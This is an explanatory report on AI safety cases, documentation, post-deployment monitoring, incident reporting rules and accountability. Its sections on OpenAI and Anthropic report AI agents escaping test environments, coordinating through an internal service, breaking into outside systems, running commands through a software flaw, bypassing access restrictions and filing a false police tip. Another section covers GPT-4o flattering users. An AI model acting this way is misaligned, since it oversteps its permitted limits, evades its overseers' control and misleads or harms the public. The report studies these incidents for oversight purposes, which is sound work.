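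A realistic test, in which engineers fed the unit simulated signals for the Ariane 5 flight, could have caught the fault even if nobody had written the assumption down. But in 1992 the project decided to leave the real units out of its full flight simulations. One reason was the assumption, which also needed checking, that the units would already have passed their own tests.

### From a datasheet to a safety case

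AI developers can record such conditions in several standard documents. The table shows what each might contain for a hospital model that predicts which patients are about to become dangerously ill.

| Document | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet for a dataset | Where the data came from, how people collected them, and suitable uses | All the patients were adults at one city hospital |
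| Model card | The model's intended uses, test results and limits | Nobody has tested the model on children |
| Stated operating range | The conditions under which the developer vouches for the system | Adult wards where nurses take regular readings |
| Safety case | An argument that the system is safe enough, with its evidence | Nurses will get warnings early enough to act |

Safety engineers call the operating range an operational design domain. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that they also draw a boundary around the system they are vouching for. If the boundary is too small, nobody deals with some of the risks. If it is too large, the designers have to answer for things they can't control.

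A safety case is the most demanding of the four because it has to connect a claim, an argument, the evidence and the assumptions behind them. For Ariane's measuring unit, the claim might have been that it would report the rocket's orientation correctly throughout the flight. The argument was that no unprotected value could grow too large, and the evidence was the engineers' analysis of the seven variables. All of it depended on the assumption that the rocket would fly roughly like an Ariane 4. A reviewer who saw all four on one page might well have asked about the new trajectory.

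### An assumption with someone attached

Suppose the hospital model relies heavily on recent blood pressure readings. A useful entry in its documents would have four parts.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Nurses measure every patient's blood pressure at least every four hours |
| Sign that it has broken | More than 10% of patients have no reading from the past four hours |
| Person who watches | The deputy head nurse, who checks the figure every Monday |
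| Action | She switches the model off on that ward, and nurses assess patients by hand until the readings recover |

The hospital then stops taking night-time readings so that patients can sleep. Suppose 20 patients a week become dangerously ill. The model flagged 14 of them when it had fresh readings but flags only eight with old ones, so staff miss six more patients a week. Assessment by hand would catch 11. If the deputy switches to assessment by hand after a week and fresh readings return a week later, staff miss six more patients in the first week and three more in the second, or nine in all. If nobody notices the problem for half a year, they miss 26 × 6 = 156 more.

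Writing down the assumption alone would have prevented none of this. Without a measurable sign, the deputy would have had nothing to check on Monday. If the document had given the 10% threshold but named nobody to check it, the figure would have gone unread. A deputy who could see the problem but had no authority to switch off the model could only have reported it by email. In each case, the ward would have used the same model in the same way as if nobody had written anything down.

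### What developers leave out of model cards

Most model cards leave out even the first of those four parts. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) used software to identify which sections developers had filled in on Hugging Face model cards. Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models in October 2022. Fewer than half had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

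| Section of the card | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they had built a model and seldom where it might fail. The limitations sections were often vague, and only 27.2% of them discussed limits of the model itself. That is about 5% of all cards, since 17.4% had a limitations section. Among the most popular models, 89.2% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production". A disclaimer may protect the developer, but it doesn't give users a specific condition to check.

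Convenience seems to explain part of this. Model-building tools had automatically written 84.8% of the sections on environmental impact. Software can calculate a model's carbon emissions more easily than it can detect that a hospital is about to change its night shift.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports more complete cards in a newer sample of 100. More than 90% gave evaluation metrics, and about 60% listed uses the model was unsuitable for. Over 80% didn't cover interpretability, which is how well people can understand the model's reasoning. The two studies chose and scored their cards differently, so we can't conclude from the higher figures that developers have improved.

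### Does anyone decide differently?

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment on 42 popular models with little or no documentation. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The researchers compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models that got no new card.

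Downloads rose moderately in the experiment. This is useful to a developer who wants people to adopt a model, but it doesn't measure safety. Suppose 1,000 people a week download a model and 100 of them use it for something it does badly. A new card might raise downloads to 1,100 and cut unsuitable uses to 50. It might also raise downloads to the same 1,100 but increase unsuitable uses to 110, because a longer card makes the model look more trustworthy. Sometimes the best thing a card can do is persuade a hospital not to download the model, which would count as a failure in this experiment.

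Other studies examine effects closer to decisions, but not the decisions themselves. In the user study in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), exploring a model's behaviour through its card helped people understand the model and what it meant for their work. The paper concludes that documentation "can spark ethical thinking, but will never substitute for it". Better understanding could plausibly lead to better decisions, but study participants don't face launch deadlines.

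The lack of evidence extends beyond these two studies. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed formats for AI documents and found that only eight came with any empirical evidence about their use. They added 14 other studies to their review. They chose publications for relevance, so they may have missed some. Both researchers work for a campaigning organisation that advises on AI policy. They describe four ways documents could help: informing users, helping teams work together, prompting developers to think about ethics, and encouraging good practice in general.

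The studies they reviewed also explain why this often doesn't happen. Staff get little time or reward for writing documents, the tools don't fit their daily work, and the people who write a document may hardly talk to those who need it. Some employees notice a problem but can't act on it, like the deputy nurse who lacked authority. Winecoff and Bogen also warn that a company may find it very difficult to reconstruct past decisions that nobody recorded at the time. That is a good reason to document a system during development, even if the document doesn't change the first release. Rotner and colleagues at MITRE also argue for documentation because other developers who reuse a system need to know its intended uses and trade-offs. Ariane 5's engineers needed this information from Ariane 4's engineers.

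### Imagining the failure in advance

People can't write down an assumption they haven't noticed. In a premortem, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, a team imagines that its project has failed and each member writes down why. At the hospital, someone might write "the nurses stopped taking readings at night", which turns a habit everyone took for granted into an explicit assumption.

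Experiments give premortems some support. In 1989, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people wrote longer explanations of an event when they were told it was certain than when it was uncertain. Whether the event was in the past or the future did not explain the difference. But a longer explanation isn't necessarily more accurate. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked people to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who used other methods, such as listing its pros and cons.

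Losing confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and Klein had an interest in the outcome. Neither experiment followed a real project to see whether a premortem prevented a failure. But a premortem takes only an afternoon, so even a small chance of finding a serious assumption probably justifies it.

### A safety case for an aircraft that everyone thought was safe

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe, a hazard that had existed in the design for decades. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but the Nimrod Review (2009), an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent one would have revealed the danger and saved the crew.

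Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. Because of this assumption, they wrote the safety case carelessly and just documented what they already believed. They never included the assumption itself among the statements to be tested.

Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher, argued in a 2011 paper on safety cases that this danger is part of the method. Engineers whose task is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't, a habit called confirmation bias. She would rather they try to show that the system is unsafe.

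Test conditions affect how much a perfect score shows about safety. Suppose an unsafe system fails one test in 1,000 under ordinary conditions and one in 20 under difficult ones. It has a 90% chance of passing 100 ordinary tests but only about a 0.6% chance of passing 100 difficult ones. A perfect score on the ordinary tests is therefore almost no evidence that the system is safe. Yet both test programmes would look equally thorough in a safety case that reported only "100 tests, no failures".

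Leveson also complained that publications on safety cases mostly gave opinions or explained how to write them, and rarely examined whether safety cases worked. She promotes a rival method, but her complaint is hard to dismiss. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil installations since the 1990s, following the Piper Alpha platform fire. It changed other rules and practices in the same period, so even a large fall in accidents would not show how much safety cases contributed. The Nimrod Review can't settle the question either, because inquiries, like failure catalogues, leave out accidents that were prevented.

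Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", to remind people what they were looking for. A stronger remedy would be to have a second team write the case against the system and to require whoever approves the system to answer both. Rotner and colleagues suggest something similar in a lesson titled "Hire a Villain".

Another remedy is independent review, but the adviser has to read the evidence and someone has to check that it did. QinetiQ, the defence company that acted as independent adviser on the Nimrod, endorsed the safety case without properly checking the work. The pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully under rules that included repeat checks of a sample of readings. A regulator could similarly pick a few claims at random from each safety case and have someone else try to disprove them.

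### OpenAI's safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage AI companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to judge compliance with future rules. OpenAI moved in this direction after its agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding good results. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

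OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. During research, the company doesn't yet trust training to make the model behave well, so it relies on isolating and monitoring the model. The plan for this stage has all four entries from the hospital example.

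| Part | OpenAI's research systems |
|---|---|
| Assumption | A model in training cannot reach the internet |
| Sign that it has broken | Monitoring detects a connection |
| Person who watches | Security staff, whom the system alerts |
| Action | The system stops the job automatically |

The assumption had already failed once after the July break-in. On 20 September, an agent training on a search task exploited a faulty setting in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. Because the assumption had failed, OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

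OpenAI can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That would have saved little time in September if most of the delay came before anyone gave the order, so the automatic stop may matter more. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out of the research systems. This is a sensible way to look for evidence against its own safety case, although OpenAI chooses the tests and judges the results.

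The July incident also shows how hard it is to define the boundary of such a system. The agents left messages for each other in an internal service that supplied software components, and reached the internet through it. A safety case that covered only the test environment could have missed that service. Long argues more generally that applying safety engineering to highly capable AI soon runs into unsolved scientific problems. Nobody can list everything people will ask a general-purpose model to do the way an engineer can list the weather conditions in which an aircraft may fly.

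Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes the most direct objection. He criticises plans under which a company must stop if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve, and companies would probably "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Westover also thinks that checks on releases come too late, because someone could steal a dangerous model before release. He wants governments to restrict AI research while scientists learn how to assess the risk.

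OpenAI's plan partly avoids the second objection, since it covers training as well as release. The first objection is strong against a claim that a model has no harmful goals, for much the same reason that Cotra doubts current alignment tests. It is weaker against a claim that a training system has no route to the internet, because people can try to disprove that. Cotra proposes that outside investigators form their own hypotheses about what could go wrong, instead of checking a company's argument line by line. They would also publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other experts could judge the investigators too. If they did this well, they would provide the counter-argument that the Nimrod's safety case lacked.

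OpenAI's formal supervision is still internal. An advisory group of its staff may examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. But OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published two days before the November plan, announced agreements with the outside organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They are to evaluate how well OpenAI's models are aligned, its safeguards and its monitoring, which its safety cases mainly depend on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them credible choices but writes that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

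These assessors could find out whether the safety cases affect OpenAI's decisions by asking how many training runs and releases the reviews have delayed, and which assumption failed each time. If the reviews have delayed none, the assessors should read the rejected objections before concluding that every model was safe.

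## Does monitoring after release catch harm in time to limit it?

A deputy head nurse who checks blood pressure readings every Monday is doing post-deployment monitoring. How much harm she prevents depends on how soon she notices a change and how quickly she can act.

### A loop and a clock

Monitoring is a loop of six steps. Suppose a city uses software to decide housing benefit claims, and an update makes it refuse 20 eligible people a day.

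| Step | In the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Set a baseline | Before the update, claimants win appeals against 2% of refusals |
| Collect signals | Staff log every refusal, appeal and complaint |
| Notice a departure | The share of successful appeals rises to 6% |
| Find the cause | An engineer discovers that the update misreads part-time wages |
| Correct it | The city restores the old version and reopens the refused claims |
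| Confirm the correction | Staff recheck a sample of new refusals and find the usual 2% of mistakes |

The total harm is the harm per day multiplied by the number of days until someone notices and repairs the fault. If the city takes 30 days to notice and 10 to repair, the software wrongly refuses 20 × (30 + 10) = 800 people. Halving the time to repair would cut this to 700, while halving the time to notice would cut it to 500. If the repair fixes only three-quarters of the errors and nobody checks it, the software goes on refusing five eligible people a day, or 300 more over the next 60 days.

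Monitoring does little for the first people a fault hurts. Even if the city pays a family the money it owes them, it can't undo their eviction.

The city could monitor the software's performance, its effects on people, or both. Performance includes how often the software crashes and how often it agrees with experienced caseworkers on a set of test claims. Effects on people include how many eligible claimants lost their benefit and how many fell behind on rent. Performance data arrive within minutes, whereas rent arrears take weeks to build up. But if the test claims include no part-time workers, the software's score will stay the same while it refuses 20 people a day.

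### What automated monitors miss

Companies seldom publish figures on how they notice faults in their AI services. One exception is *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which compares incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with incidents in its other cloud services. An incident here is any problem with the service, such as slow or garbled answers, whether or not it hurt anyone.

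| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents reported by automated monitors | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among the monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to contain an incident, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Engineers had adapted many of the monitors from older kinds of service, and almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview. One monitor in the study raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. A call that returns a fluent but nonsensical answer doesn't count as a failure, so users are often the first to report bad answers. Of the serious incidents the researchers studied in depth, 14.5% involved this kind of invalid output.

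The monitors probably missed more than 38.3% of incidents, because the data don't include incidents that nobody noticed. But the data come from one company and end in February 2024, and the company may have improved its monitors since.

Engineers contained incidents faster when a monitor had caught them, partly because the alarm often linked to a troubleshooting guide. The faults that monitors catch may also be easier to fix. In serious incidents, engineers reversed a recent change twice as often as they rewrote code (15.2% versus 7.6%), since restoring a version that worked is usually quicker.

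### What reports about medical devices leave out

Medicine has collected reports of harm for much longer. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about malfunctions likely to cause one if they happened again. The FDA has published these reports in a database called MAUDE, which it designed for hardware such as stents and hip implants.

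*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood glucose, accounted for 594 of them. They aren't necessarily the most dangerous products, because the database doesn't record how much each device is used, and their makers may report more diligently. Many reports also lacked basic facts, which were missing less often from reports on medical devices in general.

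| Missing from the report | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The labels can also mislead. Both reports labelled as deaths concerned users of the glucose monitor, but the relatives who called the company did not blame the device. A heart scan that wrongly cleared a patient was labelled as an injury from the device, although the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst. The only two reports about a system for monitoring patients remotely were labelled as malfunctions, but in both cases the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could kill someone if it happened again.

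It is often unclear whether the AI contributed to a reported event. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) found a possible link to AI in 108 of 429 reports, and too little information to judge in another 148. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes a study of 266 events in which 82% involved problems getting data to the AI, and only 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithms. Problems with how people used the devices were more common in the events that harmed patients, so a hospital that monitors only the algorithm would miss many of the risks to patients.

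The hardest problem to fix is that each report describes one patient, while many AI faults are visible only across a group. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still be right, since it left a 20% chance of that. But if the device gives 100 patients an 80% chance each and only 30 are ill, its estimates are badly wrong, and nobody could tell this from a single patient's report. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every three months on changes to their training data and to the conditions in which people use their devices.

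Many events never reach the database. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* explains that hospital staff may not connect an injury with a device, may not know how to report it, or may work where reporting is unusual. In March 2026 the FDA launched a combined system that was due to replace MAUDE in May. It should make reports easier to search, but according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the launch did not change what companies have to submit. The gaps are therefore likely to remain.

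### A chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI's written principles for the model discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no launch test for it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update.

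The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore took roughly three days to notice the problem and two more to fix it. VentureBeat (2025) reports that widespread complaints preceded the withdrawal, so users did much of the detecting.

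Speed mattered because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had seriously misled one in a million of them each day, it would have misled 2,500 people in five days and 15,000 in a month.

Monitoring worked well here, but the conditions were favourable, because anyone could notice the flattery in a single conversation and OpenAI had an earlier version ready to restore. OpenAI also measured the wrong thing, since the ratings and the trial showed whether people liked the answers but not whether the answers led them to worse decisions. OpenAI did not report how many people acted on bad advice, so we don't know how much harm the withdrawal prevented. The company promised to test for sycophancy and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the metrics look good.

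### Robotaxis and school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, footage from Atlanta showed a driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, driving around a stopped bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had used cameras on its buses to count 19 violations by Waymo's cars that school year.

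Waymo updated its software that month, but the district said at least five of the violations happened after the company had told it of a fix. In December Waymo filed a recall in the form of a software update. Violations continued, and the district reported more in January 2026. That month the NTSB, which had investigated the Tempe crash, opened its own inquiry.

Nobody reported an injured child. The district kept counting violations with its own cameras after Waymo's first repair, so it could show that the repair had not stopped them. If the only evidence had been that Waymo had installed the repair, it would have looked successful. The district's figures don't include how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus, so the updates may still have made violations less frequent.

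### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the site gave no description of a culprit.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The test was safe only under the assumption that the list covered every harmful action, and checking a police website would have shown that it did not.

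The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached an investigator. The police said that detecting and reporting it took two months, and called the delay "unacceptable". Spam filtering, rather than Anthropic's monitoring, kept the harm small.

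The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required payment. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and notified the government agencies concerned. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, and won't restore it until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Cutting off access first is sensible because it stops the harm before anyone has found a lasting repair.

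Anthropic has been slower than this at least once. In August, its staff found the fourth break-in by its models, about seven months after it happened in January.

### What companies have to report

A reporting duty depends on how a law or database defines an incident, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that the definitions differ. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm and near harm, and AIAAIC accepts public events that could cause harm. The OECD's definition of an incident and the European Union's definition of a "serious incident" both require actual harm. The false police tip would probably qualify under the first two definitions but not the others.

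| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
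| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours |
| NHTSA's order on automated vehicles | Crashes | 5 days for the most serious, monthly for minor ones |

California's rule on reporting deception is unusual because it applies before anyone gets hurt. It covers only cases where a model used deception to escape its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Each condition is open to dispute, and the developer is the first to decide whether it is met. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, found that most jurisdictions lacked both a legal mandate for reporting AI incidents and a standard procedure for it.

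These rules would probably have missed all three cases. Waymo's cars passed the buses without a crash, no one has established that OpenAI's update led to a death or serious injury, and the false tip ended up as spam. The deadlines generally run from the day the company learns of an incident, so a developer that notices a break-in after seven months and reports it 14 days later has met a 15-day deadline. Short deadlines can speed up the warning to others, but they don't make a company look harder for incidents and may even discourage it from looking.

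To measure delays, a regulator would need to know when each incident began, when someone noticed it and when the harm stopped. The European Commission's draft form asks for a start date, a detection date and an end date. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that the form doesn't define these dates, so one company could give the day it repaired the software as the end date and another the day it compensated the last victim.

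### Does reporting stop the next failure?

No study seems to have measured whether reporting AI incidents makes the same kind of failure rarer. Sidhu and colleagues describe the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage and warn that collecting reports doesn't reduce risk by itself. Someone has to work out the cause and tell people who can change other systems, and those people have to act.

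Results in individual cases are mixed. Waymo's violations continued after a federal investigation, two rounds of publicity and a recall. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent reached the internet despite precautions taken after the July break-in, but monitoring caught it within 15 minutes, whereas the July agents had coordinated for days. OpenAI may have learned to shorten such incidents before it learned to prevent them. By the formula for the benefits office, shortening them still removes most of the harm. The false police tip is not evidence either way, because it came 12 days before Anthropic disclosed its first break-ins.

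Aviation offers a more encouraging example, where pilots' reports of false ground-proximity warnings fell after the industry team CAST acted on them. That worked because CAST's members could change equipment and training at every airline. AI developers have no comparable body with that record.

To find out whether sharing fault reports prevents failures, a regulator could take the less dangerous faults that companies report, choose half at random, and send their technical details to every other developer. Six months later, it would test all the developers' systems for both the shared and the withheld faults. If the shared faults had become much rarer than the withheld ones, sharing would have prevented failures, and the regulator could then share the withheld ones too. Comparing states with and without a reporting law won't answer the question, because the same few developers serve all of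 them.

### Too little data and too many alarms

Some harms are spread so thinly that no victim notices them. If hiring software cut women's chance of an interview from 10% to 9%, 50,000 female applicants would lose 500 interviews between them, but no individual woman could tell that she had been affected. Sidhu and colleagues note that developers may be unable to detect diffuse harms and depend on reports from the people affected, who in this example would report nothing.

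Data pooled from many employers could reveal a gap of one percentage point between women's and men's interview rates. With 50,000 women and 50,000 men, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 points, so the gap would be clear. An employer with 200 applicants of each sex has a standard error of almost three points and couldn't distinguish the gap from chance. In practice, the software's vendor or a regulator has to combine the employers' figures.

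AI also lacks a widely used system for collecting reports of near misses, which industries with a long history of dangerous accidents gather routinely. Such a system should record events like Waymo's cars passing buses. People do report dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone when a system allows it. In the study that Macquarie University describes, 66% of the events were hazards and 4% were near misses that a user had caught in time. Collecting these reports would make more work for companies and regulators, who might have to read thousands of trivial ones to find an important one.

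Automated monitoring has the same problem on a larger scale. In Anthropic's wider search for break-ins, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. A person who spent one minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them. Anthropic had Claude review them instead, and it found the four known incidents again. Using Claude makes the workload manageable, but as a reviewer it may overlook the same things it overlooked as an agent. Anthropic could measure this by hiding known violations among the transcripts and counting how many the review catches.

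More monitoring also means companies read and store more of what people tell their chatbots, including the deeply personal questions that OpenAI found users asking. Removing names only partly protects users, since attackers can sometimes work out who wrote an anonymized record. Monitoring a system's effects can require less personal data than monitoring its conversations. The benefits office needs only weekly counts of refusals and successful appeals to notice a problem. It needs individual files to find the cause, but it could keep them locked until the counts change and then open only a sample.

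## Does assigning responsibility change what people do?

When successful appeals start to rise at the benefits office, someone has to decide whether to review the files and stop the software. Layered accountability should ensure that someone is assigned this decision, has the authority to act and expects to be questioned if they do nothing. Psychologists have studied for decades whether expecting such questions improves people's decisions, and some of their experiments involved people supervising machines.

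### Who signs, who can stop it and who answers

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for a system's risks among what risk managers call three lines. For example, when a bank wants to install a new version of the software that scores its loan applicants, the staff who run the software are responsible for its risks, a separate team challenges their decisions, and internal auditors check both groups. The board answers for the whole company, and regulators and courts can hold it to account from outside.

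| Who | Before the release | Power to stop it | Answers afterwards for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of lending | Signs the release and lists its known risks | Can withdraw the software at any time | Harm to applicants, and the repair |
| Risk team | Looks for flaws in her case | Can block the release | Objections it missed or dropped |
| Internal audit | Checks a sample of earlier releases | None, but reports directly to the board | Warning the board if the other two are failing |
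| Board | Decides how much risk the bank will accept | Can overrule anyone in the bank | The bank's conduct as a whole |
| Regulator and courts | Set and interpret the rules | Can order a halt | Their own decisions, to legislators and higher courts |

The head of lending may want the new version of the software because it brings in business, so the risk team needs its own budget and a manager who doesn't report to her. If she and the risk team disagree, the chief executive decides and writes down why. If the software then refuses thousands of good customers, the board can find out who knew of the problem and who chose to go ahead. Without that record, the head of lending can say the risk team raised no objection, and the risk team can say it only gave advice.

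Extra layers can also make each person less careful. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, distinguishes responsibility, the duty to carry out a task, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision. People who share a task may unconsciously leave it to each other, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, and they may do the same with an automated system. The head of lending might sign without reading the test results because she expects the risk team to read them, while the risk team assumes she knows her own software.

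### When being answerable improves judgement

*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) defines accountability by who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. Changing any of these can change its effect. In some experiments, people who expected to explain themselves judged probabilities more accurately and took evidence against their views more seriously. In others, they became defensive, stuck with failing projects because of what they had already spent, or let irrelevant details sway them.

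*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias and when it makes bias worse. According to a master's thesis that summarises the review, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), the benefits were usually greatest when people learned before deciding that they would have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they did not know. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that people must also respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. He added that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

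These conditions make sense at the bank. If the head of lending knows that the chief executive wants the new software, it is easiest for her to agree and collect arguments in favour. If she doesn't know what the person questioning her thinks, she has to prepare for objections from several sides. If the questions come only after she has signed, she has a reason to defend her decision.

Few workplaces meet the conditions because, as Wilkins notes, employees usually know whom they answer to. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about the text of an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to favour whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. A bank could imitate the laboratory conditions by having its head of lending write down her reasons before her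 questioner is chosen at random. The questioner might be a risk analyst, a lawyer or someone who handles complaints. This is only an inference from the experiments, though, and a bank that tried it should check whether its decisions improved.

The bank also has to choose whether to judge her on how she reached the decision (process accountability) or on what happened next (outcome accountability). Tetlock and Mellers, writing about intelligence analysts, warn that people who answer for process can spend their effort on looking rigorous, while those who answer for outcomes can manipulate the numbers. Division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, whose bonuses depended on earnings rising every year, did so by changing the timing of shipments and paying in advance for services, at a cost to the company. A manager whose bonus depends on having few AI incidents could similarly record some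 of them as user error.

Outcomes are also a poor measure of a manager's care when disasters are rare. Suppose a careful manager's system has a 2% chance of a serious incident each year and a careless manager's has a 6% chance. After a year, 98 of 100 careful managers and 94 of 100 careless ones would have a clean record. The bank would learn more from how each manager tested her system. But wrongly refused loans are common enough to count, and a manager who follows every procedure while they keep increasing should have to explain why.

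*Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that neither kind of accountability significantly improved people's moral judgements. It also cites an analysis of many earlier studies, which found that the effect of accountability on performance ratings varied greatly, depending partly on who held the rater to account and whether the study took place in a laboratory.

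### Checking a machine that is usually right

Many AI policies rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. But people who work with automation tend to overlook problems because the machine didn't report them (omission errors), or follow wrong instructions without checking them against better information (commission errors). Researchers call this tendency automation bias.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how common these errors are. Eighty students worked through a simulated flight in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and followed their position on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to report six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

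| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not report | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, compared with 3% for those working alone, and followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Yet they underestimated its reliability, thinking on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. These students already expected mistakes, so a warning that "AI can make mistakes" is unlikely to be enough.

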